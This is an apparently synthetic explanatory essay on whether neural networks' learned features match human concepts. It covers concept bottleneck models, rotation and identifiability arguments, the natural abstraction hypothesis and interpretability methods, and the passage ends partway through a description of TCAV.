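# Concept Learning and Representation Learning: Must a Neural Network's Features Match Human Concepts?

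## What concept learning and representation learning are

In representation learning, a machine learning system learns its own description of the data, whereas older methods relied on one that an engineer had designed by hand. Nearly every neural network does this. For example, a network that names the bird in a photograph turns the pixels into intermediate quantities that nobody chose, then uses them to produce its answer. Concept learning also requires some of these quantities to mean what people mean by particular words, such as "wing colour". Researchers disagree about whether a network's intermediate quantities come to match human concepts without this requirement, partly because they use "concept", "represent" and "learn" in different ways.

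### A classifier with three hidden units

Suppose a small network sorts bird photographs into five species. Its input is a list of pixel values, and its output is a score for each species. The layer just before the output is a hidden layer of three units, often called neurons. For each photograph, a unit computes one number by taking a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applying a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. A training algorithm sets the weights by measuring how wrong the species scores are, changing every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over many photographs.

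The layer's three numbers for a photograph form its activation vector, such as (2, 1, 1) for a crow. A direction is a weighted combination of units. For example, half of unit 1, minus half of unit 2, plus half of unit 3 is a direction, and its value for the crow is 1. A single unit is also a direction, with all the weight on that unit. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents internally, whether or not people have a name for it.

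An engineer can train this network in two ways. In the free version, training penalises only errors about species, and the three units can take any values that reduce those errors. In the concept-trained version, a person has also labelled the photographs for wing colour, beak shape and size, and training penalises the network when unit 1 fails to indicate dark wings, unit 2 a hooked beak, or unit 3 a large bird. The numbers below are invented but consistent with each other.

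| Bird | Dark wings | Hooked beak | Large | Concept-trained layer | Free layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | yes | no | yes | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
| Blackbird | yes | no | no | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Swan | no | no | yes | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Golden eagle | yes | yes | yes | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) |
| White budgerigar | no | yes | no | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

In the free layer, unit 1 adds dark wings to large size, unit 2 adds a hooked beak to large size, and unit 3 adds dark wings to a hooked beak. Unit 1 has the value 1 for both the blackbird, which is small and black, and the swan, which is large and white, so anyone who looked at that unit alone would struggle to name it. The direction described two paragraphs earlier is easier to name, because its value is 1 for the three dark-winged birds and 0 for the two pale ones. Wing colour can therefore be read from the free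 layer, but only by using all three units.

For telling species apart, the two layers are equally good. Write $c$ for the concept-trained activation vector and $h$ for the free one. Then

$$h = Mc, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $M$ has an inverse. If the output layer computes its scores as $Wc$, then output weights $WM^{-1}$ give exactly the same scores from $h$. An error measure that depends only on the species scores therefore has the same value for both layers. (The training algorithm or the architecture may still favour one of them for other reasons, and the dispute is partly about whether they do.)

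### Representation learning

The free version is an ordinary case of representation learning. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), the classic statement of the field, defines it as turning data into a form from which a classifier or other predictor can easily extract useful information. This definition doesn't mention people, and a representation is good if it helps the predictor.

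Much of the case for distributed representations is that they can separate more categories with the same number of units. If each category has its own unit, three units separate three categories. In a distributed representation, each item involves many units and each unit helps represent many items, so three on-off units can separate up to eight categories, and each additional unit doubles that number. The drawback is that a single unit need not stand for anything in particular.

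Bengio and colleagues also wanted learned codes to disentangle the factors behind the data, so that the lighting in a photograph, for example, is represented separately from the shape of the object. In its strict form, disentanglement means that each internal variable depends on at most one underlying factor, a condition the free bird layer plainly fails. They acknowledged that they had no training target for disentanglement. A classifier can be trained to minimise its mistakes, but nobody knew how to turn "separate the underlying factors" into a number to minimise, or whether anything was necessary beyond fitting the data well. They also assumed that things of one kind tend to cluster in the data, with few examples between clusters, and suggested that people have named categories because of this structure.

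### Concept learning, older and newer

The phrase "concept learning" comes from psychology, where it meant the human ability to learn categories and recognise new instances of them, according to the entry *Concept Learning* in the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning*. The landmark work was *A Study of Thinking* (1956) by Bruner, Goodnow and Austin. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a textbook chapter by Mitchell (1997), gave machine learning its standard definition of concept learning as inferring a yes-or-no function from labelled examples. For example, the concept "bird" is a function that gives "yes" for birds and "no" for all other animals.

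His worked example is the set of days on which a man called Aldo enjoys his water sport. Six attributes describe each day. A simple algorithm starts with the strictest possible rule and loosens it only as much as needed to include each day Aldo enjoys. After the first such day, the rule requires sun, warm air, normal humidity, strong wind, warm water and a steady forecast. An enjoyable day with high humidity removes the humidity condition, and a later one with cool water and a changing forecast removes the water and forecast conditions, leaving sun, warm air and strong wind. The learner has found a category, but a person supplied the attributes it used, such as sun, wind and humidity. Cognitive scientists who still use "concept learning" in this older sense care most about how little evidence people need. Parab (2026), in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, cites experiments in which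 three-year-olds learned a new word from a single example.

In Mitchell's sense, both versions of the bird classifier learn concepts, namely the species they output. The newer sense concerns the inside of the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a larger classifier similar to the concept-trained one, using 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They resized one layer of an image network to have one unit for each of 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and trained those units to match attribute labels. The network is called a concept bottleneck model because it computes the species from its attribute predictions alone. From here on, concept learning means training chosen internal variables to match named human concepts, usually with labels.

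Some papers use "concept learning" more broadly. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) includes "unsupervised concept learning", in which a model forms its concepts from the task without concept labels, and notes that nobody then controls which concepts emerge. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for how language models learn categories such as part of speech just by predicting the next word or word fragment. By the definitions above, both are representation learning.

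### What it takes to represent a human concept

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) focuses on what concepts do and sets aside the old debate about what they are. Concepts sort things. The concept of a metro, for example, applies to the Munich and London metros but not to a bicycle. Concepts also give people abilities. A child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen before. She may have the concept only partly, if she can add positive numbers but not negative ones.

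He defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate effectively about. This definition is easy to meet, and the concepts that meet it change over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and hunters of 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody now understands.

He then sets two conditions, both required, for saying that a part of a model represents a concept. The first is coactivation, which means the part responds when the input is an instance of the concept. The second is functional role, which means that removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the model's predictions.

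Both tests are easy to try on the toy classifier. If we set unit 1 to zero in the concept-trained layer while the network processes a crow, the activation vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 1), which is the swan's vector, and the network outputs "swan". Unit 1 passes both tests for dark wings. In the free layer, the same intervention changes the crow's vector from (2, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1), which is the white budgerigar's. This removes the dark wings, but it also removes the large size and adds a hooked beak. Unit 1 in this layer therefore affects wing colour without representing it specifically.

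A pattern across units can succeed even when no single unit does. Dark wings contribute (1, 0, 1) to the free layer, and subtracting that from the crow's vector leaves (1, 1, 0), which is the swan's vector. Reading wing colour off the layer took a different vector, with weights ½, −½ and ½, because reading a concept and changing it are separate operations when units mix concepts. Freiesleben's definition allows for such a pattern, since a "model part" may be a composition of several variables.

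His definition of a human concept requires only one person, which leaves open whose concepts a network ought to match. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, make the person part of the definition. "Intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. They want semantic alignment, a match between what an internal variable responds to and what a given person means by its name. This is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values. They show that semantic alignment is stricter than disentanglement. For example, a unit in a bird classifier that tracked only ultraviolet reflectance would be perfectly disentangled, but most birdwatchers would have no word for what it tracks.

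### Four questions about one claim

"The network has learned wing colour" can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, found the same problem in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. They separate four aspects of a representation: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, its format is usable, and the system actually uses it. For a trained network, it also matters whether the information is held in one unit and whether the training objective required it.

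Researchers usually test whether a network contains a piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from the network's activation vectors. A linear probe computes $g(Wh + b)$, a weighted sum of the units followed by a simple function, so it tests whether one or a few directions carry the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that this is a narrower test than whether the information is present. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but that identity becomes linearly readable only after much further processing. Probes can also overstate what a network represents, because a probe may simply memorise a label for each word. Wang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a probe trained on randomly assigned labels.

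The full-sized bird experiment shows how hard a probe result can be to interpret. Koh and colleagues found that linear probes got 9.3% of attribute labels wrong on a standard network trained only on species, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for networks trained on the attribute labels. But they had given every bird of a species the same labels (if more than half the crows had black wings, they labeled all crows as having black wings), so a layer that identified every bird's species correctly would contain every attribute in some form. The standard network misclassified 17.5% of the birds. The gap may therefore be partly due to information the layer lacks, and partly due to information it contains but a linear probe can't extract.

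A layer can contain a concept without having a single unit for it, as the free bird layer does with all three concepts. A layer can even hold more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test whether a single unit carries a concept instead of assuming that it does. They cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which task variables could still be read from the population after the individually selective neurons were left out. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) distinguish between a unit that carries all of a concept and a unit that carries only that concept. By their account, ordinary training ensures neither property, while concept bottleneck training ensures the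 first but leaves the unit free to carry other information.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that information can be left over from earlier processing without affecting anything downstream. A probe also cannot identify the direction that the network relies on, because many probes can be equally accurate while picking out different directions, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes. For example, if the only photographs available showed crows, eagles and budgerigars, a probe for dark wings could pick out the direction for size instead and still classify every photograph correctly.

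Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses the information it contains. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) replaced activations at chosen image positions in vision models that count objects, then checked whether the answer changed. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions showing objects, yet replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from such positions, but replacing the activations flipped the answer. So how well a probe can read information from a position does not show whether the network uses it there. A small effect from an intervention does not prove that a component was unused, either. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with language models, in which later components partly compensate after researchers disable one.

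Whether training required a network to encode a concept depends on the training objective, so inspecting the finished network cannot answer the question. The concept-trained bird classifier had to report wing colour in unit 1 because it was penalised for failing to do so. The free classifier had no such penalty, but it still had to separate crows from swans, which differ only in wing colour in the toy data. Its task therefore required the information but no particular format. Networks also learn things their task does not require, such as the linguistic properties that Hu and colleagues cite in language models.

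### Three views

One view is that training has to tie a network's internal variables to human concepts, using concept labels or some comparable constraint, because the task alone doesn't determine which variables the network uses. A second view is that networks learn human concepts on their own, because the categories people name follow structure in the world that any good predictor has to capture. A third view is that networks use features people have no concept for, because many features that predict well, such as fine texture in an image, are ones people don't attend to or name.

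Freiesleben breaks the popular belief about neural networks into three assumptions. He finds solid evidence that networks predict well, mixed evidence that they learn human concepts, and weak evidence that they store those concepts in single units. He guesses that networks learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and that people lack more useful concepts than they have.

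## The view that human meaning has to be imposed by training

The case for this view generalises from the two bird layers, which gave the same species scores and so the same error. Rearranging a hidden layer never changes the task loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, as long as the output weights compensate. Reducing the task loss therefore does not favour a layer with one unit per concept over a layer that mixes them. Anyone who needs a particular unit to mean a particular thing has to add something to the objective that differs in value between those layers.

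### The term that concept learning adds

Concept bottleneck models add it directly. Koh and colleagues write such a model's answer to an input $x$ as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ predicts the concepts and $f$ computes the answer from those predictions. Training the two together minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error in the final answer, and $L_{\text{concept}}$ is the sum of the concept units' errors, each measured against its own label. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of concept errors relative to task errors. At $\lambda = 0$ the concept labels have no effect, and the network trains like an ordinary one. As $\lambda$ grows, training approaches sequential training, which first fits $g$ to the concept labels and then fits $f$ to the predictions of $g$.

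Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ for their bird task and $\lambda = 1$ for a second task, which graded arthritis from knee X-rays by first predicting ten clinical variables such as bone spurs. Named units are useful here because a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an imaging artefact can overwrite that unit, and $f$ recomputes the grade. This helps her only if the unit means "bone spur", which labels alone may not ensure.

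The concept term has to evaluate each unit separately. A weaker term that only required the concepts to be readable from the layer as a whole would allow units to mix concepts, as long as the concepts could still be separated.

### A rotation that the task loss cannot detect

For a network with no nonlinear step, the proof that rearrangements cost nothing is very short. Let the hidden vector be $h = Wx$ and the output $y = Vh$. Choose any invertible matrix $R$, replace $W$ by $RW$, and replace $V$ by $VR^{-1}$. The new hidden vector is $Rh$, and the new output is

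$$y' = VR^{-1}RWx = VWx = y.$$

Every unit may change, but no output changes for any input.

Suppose the input already consists of two numbers, one for dark wings and one for a hooked beak, and the task is to count how many of the two traits a bird has. One solution copies the input into the hidden layer, so $W$ is the identity matrix, and adds the two units, so $V = (1 \;\; 1)$. Now rotate the layer by about 53 degrees:

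$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad VR^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Bird | Concept labels, and original units | Rotated units | Output of either network | Squared concept error after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbird | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 |
| White budgerigar | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Golden eagle | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | 2 | 1.6 |
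| Swan | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

For the eagle, the rotated network computes (−0.2)(−0.2) + (1.4)(1.4) = 2, as before. Both networks have a task loss of zero, but the rotation raises the average concept loss from 0 to 0.8, so the original layer has the lower total loss for any $\lambda$ above zero.

After the rotation, the label "dark wings" no longer fits unit 1. Its value is higher for the white swan than for the dark eagle, so no cut-off on it separates dark wings from pale ones. The layer still encodes wing colour, because 0.6 times unit 1 plus 0.8 times unit 2 equals exactly 1 for the two dark-winged birds and 0 for the others. The rotation changes which directions match the concepts, and those directions no longer line up with individual units.

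Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of error-minimising weights for two-layer linear networks and showed that these weights can vary widely. For a task that required the network to place items in a hierarchy, they chose a perfect solution whose hidden vectors form the outline of an elephant when plotted.

Other pressures on training, such as the common penalty on large weights, narrow this freedom. Braun and colleagues showed that among the solutions with the smallest weights, the training data completely determine how similar any two items' hidden vectors are. In the hierarchy task, those similarities partly follow the hierarchy. Networks whose outputs must be robust to random noise in their weights also need hidden layers that reflect the task, but robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't require this. Even in the smallest-weight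 solutions, the hidden vectors can still be rotated or reflected together, so the penalty doesn't determine what any single unit represents. It also doesn't favor either of the two bird networks, because the squared weights add up to 4 in both.

### What a ReLU changes

Practical networks put a nonlinear step between layers. The most familiar is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. If the rotated bird layer passes through a ReLU, the budgerigar's vector becomes (0, 0.6) and the eagle's becomes (0, 1.4). The second unit would need an output weight of about 1.67 to produce 1 for the budgerigar, but about 1.43 to produce 2 for the eagle, so no output weights work for both. Adding a constant to the output wouldn't help, because the swan's output has to stay at 0.

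Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, calculated which linear rearrangements can pass through various nonlinear steps. Without a nonlinear step, every invertible matrix can. With a ReLU, only reordering the units, multiplying a unit by a positive number, and combinations of the two can. Multiplying works because doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its value, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Neither operation changes a unit's meaning, so a dark-wings unit still represents dark wings if it moves to another position or outputs 2 where it used to output 1.

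The ReLU therefore makes the individual units a special set of axes, whereas a linear layer has no special axes. Godfrey and colleagues looked for signs of this in trained image classifiers using network dissection, a method that counts the units whose activity matches a labelled visual concept. In ResNet-50, a standard network, rotating the axes away from the individual units lowered the count. When they retrained the network without the ReLU on the output of its blocks, rotation no longer lowered the count. In ConvNeXt, another architecture without a nonlinear step at that point, rotation raised it.

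So the rotation argument needs further premises to reach the same conclusion about ReLU networks. Some are available, because Godfrey and colleagues' calculation covers rearrangements that work for every possible activation vector, and real inputs may produce only some of those vectors. For instance, the free three-unit layer in the first bird example contains no negative values, so a ReLU leaves it unchanged, and it still separates all five species even though its concepts are thoroughly mixed.

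Spare units also let a network's features vary without changing its function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one nonlinear hidden layer and more units than their function requires. It proves that a broad class of function-preserving changes consists of adding, duplicating and rescaling features. For example, a unit whose outgoing weight is zero can respond to anything. Two wide networks can therefore compute exactly the same function even though the similarities between hidden vectors in one are almost uncorrelated with those in the other. But in a ReLU network, some unit must still switch on or off wherever the function bends. The paper also gives conditions under which choosing the smallest weights makes the similarities unique.

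Depth makes it harder to characterize which networks compute the same function. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that for some networks, reordering and rescaling neurons are the only changes that preserve the function, and describes four ways in which other networks allow more. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a network with two hidden layers that computes the same function as a network with one, so no rearrangement within a layer could turn the first into the second.

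In practice, training also produces different layers when networks start from different random weights. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one such image classifier to the later layers of another. When they let an arbitrary linear map translate between the halves, the joined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When they allowed only reordering and rescaling of units, accuracy fell noticeably further, though by less than ten percentage points at all but one layer. The two networks evidently don't contain the same units in a different order, so they can hardly both match one list of human concepts unit by unit.

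### Factors that the data do not reveal

A separate result concerns the data, and it holds however nonlinear the network is. Research on disentanglement usually assumes that a few independent factors, such as an object's position and colour, produce each image. A learner sees the images and tries to recover the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone can't be enough. For any two or more independent factors $z$ with a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

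$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In words, each new factor depends on every old one.

The bird rotation supplies a simple case. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

$$z_1' = 0.6z_1 - 0.8z_2, \qquad z_2' = 0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2.$$

Each new factor has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the covariance between them is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the new factors are also independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. (For factors with other distributions, one can stretch each into a bell curve, rotate, and stretch back.) Any process that makes images from $z$ can equally well be described as making the same images from $z'$. A learner whose variables track $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately mixes $z_1'$ and $z_2'$, and it cannot determine from the images which pair is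 the real one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinitely many images would not help.

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Something is identifiable if it is the same in all models that fit the data perfectly, apart from unimportant differences such as order or scale. The same problem affects attempts to find concepts inside a trained network. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) notes that many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activation vectors equally well, although it also holds that supervised and unsupervised methods do not differ in kind.

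The theorem covers arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues noted that real data may have structure that the right built-in assumptions could exploit. The *Commentary* adds that some models may naturally settle on $z$ rather than a mixed alternative. To see what happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets whose true factors were known, using six methods meant to encourage disentanglement. They ran each method at six strengths, with 50 random seeds for each setting.

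The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Some runs did separate the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels. When they chose settings by their score on one data set and one measure of disentanglement, those settings matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time on a different data set and measure. This is fair evidence against the methods of that period. But all six were variants of one kind of network, and the images were simple renderings, so the experiment doesn't show how much structure a large network might find in richer data.

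### What a little supervision restores

The theorem applies to a learner that has only the raw data, and fairly weak extra information can be enough to avoid its conclusion. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a simple concept as a direction $a$ in a hidden space of factors, so that an image with factors $z$ has the concept to degree $\langle a, z \rangle$, a weighted sum of the factors. The function that turns factors into images may be highly nonlinear, as long as it is smooth and never makes the same image from two different sets of factors. The learner receives one general collection of images and several that someone has filtered by concept, possibly with noise, such as one of dark red objects and another of small objects.

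Rajendran and colleagues proved that $n + 2$ collections are typically enough to identify $n$ such concepts. If a thousand factors produce the images and a researcher cares about five concepts, seven collections are enough, whereas methods that try to recover every factor generally need about a thousand. Any two models that fit all the collections must then agree on how strongly each image has each concept, up to the order of the concepts, a scale factor and a constant shift. Researchers don't have to specify which concepts each collection was filtered by. The collections must be varied enough, however, and for any two concepts at least one collection must be filtered by the first and not the second.

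People still supply the concepts here, because someone has to choose to filter by "dark red", but the theorem removes the need to label images one at a time. On synthetic data with two to four concepts, the learned values matched the true ones with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. Rajendran and colleagues also suggest that the training data of large language models are diverse enough to essentially meet their conditions. If so, such models might identify many concepts without deliberate filtering. But their language-model experiment doesn't test this suggestion, because it assumes that the model already represents truthfulness as a direction.

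Causal assumptions can also help recover the factors underlying the data. Experiments that alter one factor at a time, or video frames in a known order, contain information about these factors that a set of unrelated images lacks. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) first learns variables with causal methods, without labels, then uses a small number of labels to work out which variable corresponds to which concept and how to convert one into the other.

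### A match with a particular person's concepts

In all these theorems, the target is the factors that produced the data. Marconato and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target if people are supposed to understand the result, because a network could recover those factors perfectly and still be unreadable. In their model, the world's factors produce an input, which the machine turns into its own variables and a person separately turns into her own concepts. Her concepts can be coarser than the factors, as when a colour-blind person cannot distinguish wavelengths that helped to form the image. They can also divide the world up differently from the factors. Most people don't understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but almost everyone uses the concept of "redness", which is not one of the causes of the apple's appearance.

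They describe the match they want as a game of transferring names. In the game, a person has a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the machine's variables. She turns the knob for size and watches the display. If she can work out which variable changes with size, and how, she can label it "size".

The formal definition of alignment follows the game. Each machine variable $M_j$ that is supposed to be readable must have the form

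$$M_j = \mu_j(H_{\pi(j)}, N_j),$$

where $H_{\pi(j)}$ is the one human concept that it follows and $N_j$ is random noise. This sets two requirements. As long as that concept stays put, forcing the other concepts to change must not move $M_j$. And as the concept increases, $M_j$ must on average always rise or always fall.

The first requirement is equivalent to disentanglement, and the second makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. For example, a unit might have the value 2 for small birds, 3 for medium ones and 1 for large ones. It depends on size alone, so it is perfectly disentangled, but a person who had seen its values for small and medium birds would guess wrongly about large ones.

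The rotated bird layer fails the definition's first requirement because turning the wing knob from pale to dark moves unit 1 by 0.6 and unit 2 by 0.8, and turning the beak knob also moves both units. Reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers are the only linear rearrangements that a ReLU permits in general, and they preserve alignment because they never break either requirement.

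Marconato and colleagues loosen the definition for groups of concepts that belong together. A machine may store an object's position in polar coordinates while a person thinks in terms of left-right and up-down, because she can still follow how the group as a whole behaves. She couldn't follow a group that blended nose shape with sky colour. Their definition also allows for concepts that affect each other. Someone who knows that metal changes colour when heated expects the colour reading to change when she turns the temperature knob, and would distrust a display if it stayed the same.

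Because the definition refers to one person's concepts, training has to achieve more than the formula for $L_{\text{concept}}$ suggests. That term measures agreement with whoever supplied the labels, often crowd workers or a public data set, and a specialist may use the same word differently. Marconato and colleagues don't require a perfect match, since people communicate well enough with slightly different meanings. For example, a model that grades apples needs its "colour" variable to behave properly for red but not for blue.

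Alignment also affects how many labelled examples it takes to match a layer's features to named concepts. By one estimate, separating $\ell$ on-off concepts in a mixed layer might take up to $2^\ell$ labelled examples, while for an aligned layer the number grows only in proportion to $\ell$. For ten concepts, that means about a thousand examples for the mixed layer and perhaps a few dozen for the aligned one.

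### Does it follow that the concepts are missing?

The argument refutes one claim, that a low task loss guarantees a match between units and human concepts. This matters a good deal to someone in the radiologist's position, because even a ReLU network's units can be reordered without changing the loss, so no task loss can ensure in advance that unit 1 will be the one for bone spurs. But she might still find such a unit by looking for it after training.

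Whether there is anything to find depends on which of the equally good layers training picks, and training doesn't pick at random. The architecture, the starting weights, any penalty on large weights and the data all favour some layers over others. Only four rotations of the two-unit bird layer put each concept on a unit of its own, so a random choice would almost certainly miss them, but that doesn't show that training would. Godfrey and colleagues' rotation test is direct evidence that training doesn't choose at random. Rotating the units of ResNet-50 reduced the number that matched a human visual concept, which would not have happened if the units had been placed at random with respect to those concepts. Nobody had trained the units on concept labels. A match in network dissection is only a correlation, but it is more than the rearrangement argument would lead anyone to expect.

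The argument is weaker still against concepts stored along directions, since an invertible rearrangement never deletes information. A concept disappears from a layer only if training discards it, which can happen in the bird example. The task there was to count traits, and the squared weights added up to 4 in both solutions. By Braun and colleagues' formula, they add up to about 2.8 in the solution with the smallest weights, whose hidden layer keeps only the sum of the two traits. The blackbird and the white budgerigar then get identical activation vectors, so no probe could recover the colour of their wings. Concept labels would have prevented this, but so would a task that required separate outputs for wings and beak, because even the smallest-weight solution would then have to keep both.

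## The view that networks arrive at human concepts on their own

A task with separate outputs for wings and beak forces a network to represent the two traits separately, even if nobody labels the hidden layer. People who hold the second view think most demanding tasks work this way. They argue that people have a word for "hooked beak" because hooked beaks go with other things worth knowing, such as what a bird eats. A network predicts the same world better if it learns the same regularities, so training it to predict well already pushes it toward human concepts.

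Freiesleben sets out the popular version of the argument. Networks now do things that only people could do before, such as writing text. People rely on concepts to do these things, so networks must have developed the same concepts. The conclusion doesn't follow as stated, because two systems can do the same task in different ways, as a child and a calculator do when they add. To support it, we would need a reason to think that few ways of categorizing the world allow good prediction.

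### Natural abstraction

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, looks for that reason in physics. A resistor contains a vast number of jostling molecules, but almost nothing about them makes a difference to a capacitor elsewhere in the circuit. Noise in the wires and air between the two wipes out the details, and what remains is the resistor's simple relation between voltage and current. If $X$ is the full state of one part of the world, $Y$ is something far away, and $f(X)$ is a short summary of $X$, then

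$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

Anyone who knows the summary can predict $Y$ as well as someone who knows every molecule. Wentworth calls such a summary an abstraction. Chaos also produces abstractions. In a sealed box of bouncing balls, a small uncertainty about one ball's path grows with each collision, until only the quantities that never change are still predictable: the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Physicists use these same quantities to describe a gas.

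The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims. Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, the information that still matters at a distance fits in a short summary. Human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence means that a wide variety of minds and machines learn roughly the same summaries. Wentworth wanted to test the hypothesis but wrote that the tools for doing so did not yet exist. He planned to simulate physical systems in detail, compute which information survives at a distance, and check whether networks trained on the simulations learned those summaries. In a set of slides, he applies the hypothesis to "most human concepts", which allows for exceptions. *Natural Abstractions*, a later restatement and critique, separates the hypothesis from one particular mathematical account of what the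 abstractions are, so the hypothesis could hold even if that account is wrong.

In the discussion below *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter pointed out that the physics shows only that useful summaries exist, not that each system has a unique best one, and that rival schools in science suggest otherwise. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer between two islands by tracking how a third, sometimes imaginary, island moves against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and the navigators struggled with maps drawn from above, although both groups had human brains and dealt with the same ocean. A third commenter doubted that the hypothesis covers "justice" as well as it covers "tree", since people's idea of justice probably depends on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history.

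Wentworth replied that needs do affect which abstractions a mind uses. People on a tropical island, for example, have no use for "snow". But he holds that the available abstractions are discrete, so two minds' concepts of snow can't differ by only a tiny amount. He argues that people could not otherwise learn a word from a handful of examples. Similar brains and upbringings might explain that ability equally well. His concession about needs also implies that a network with different needs may lack many human concepts, even if the ones it shares with people match exactly.

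### Features, circuits and universality

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the internals of image classifiers and made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network, that they correspond to directions, and that people can understand them. The second is that the weights connecting features form circuits, which people can also understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

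A passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* describes a network that assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car from wheels and windows. These circuits provide a way to check the names given to units. A unit that responds to photographs of cars might be responding to roads. If its incoming weights favour windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part, the label "car" is much more likely to be correct. Much of this evidence concerns single neurons, whose reliability is a separate question.

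Universality is the claim most relevant to human concepts, and Freiesleben takes it to mean that certain tasks require a universal set of concepts. But the claim doesn't mention people, so every network could learn the same features and people could still have no words for them.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks later work often relied on a more ambitious assumption that few people stated outright, which he calls the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, everything a network computes consists of operations on directions in its activation space, and each direction stands for something a person can understand on its own. A long enough list of features would then describe the network completely. Smith accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions.

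Smith objects that a computation can depend on variables that have no meaning outside it. A loop counter has a definite function in a computer program but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and a network may have similar variables. A system can also have knowledge that no part of it represents. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it ranks one move above another because a very long search favoured it, the reason may not be recorded anywhere inside it. Finally, saying that a network recognises Arabic by activating an "Arabic" feature leaves open how the network computes that feature. Citing further features raises the same question about them, so the explanation has to end in machinery that is not itself a list of concepts.

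These are good objections to the idea that a catalogue of features could be complete, but they don't give us reason to doubt that networks learn features for wheels and windows.

### Reading human concepts out of a network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that lets researchers look for a concept they choose in a trained network. For example, they can test whether stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" score.

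1. Collect some pictures of stripes and some random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activation vectors at one layer.
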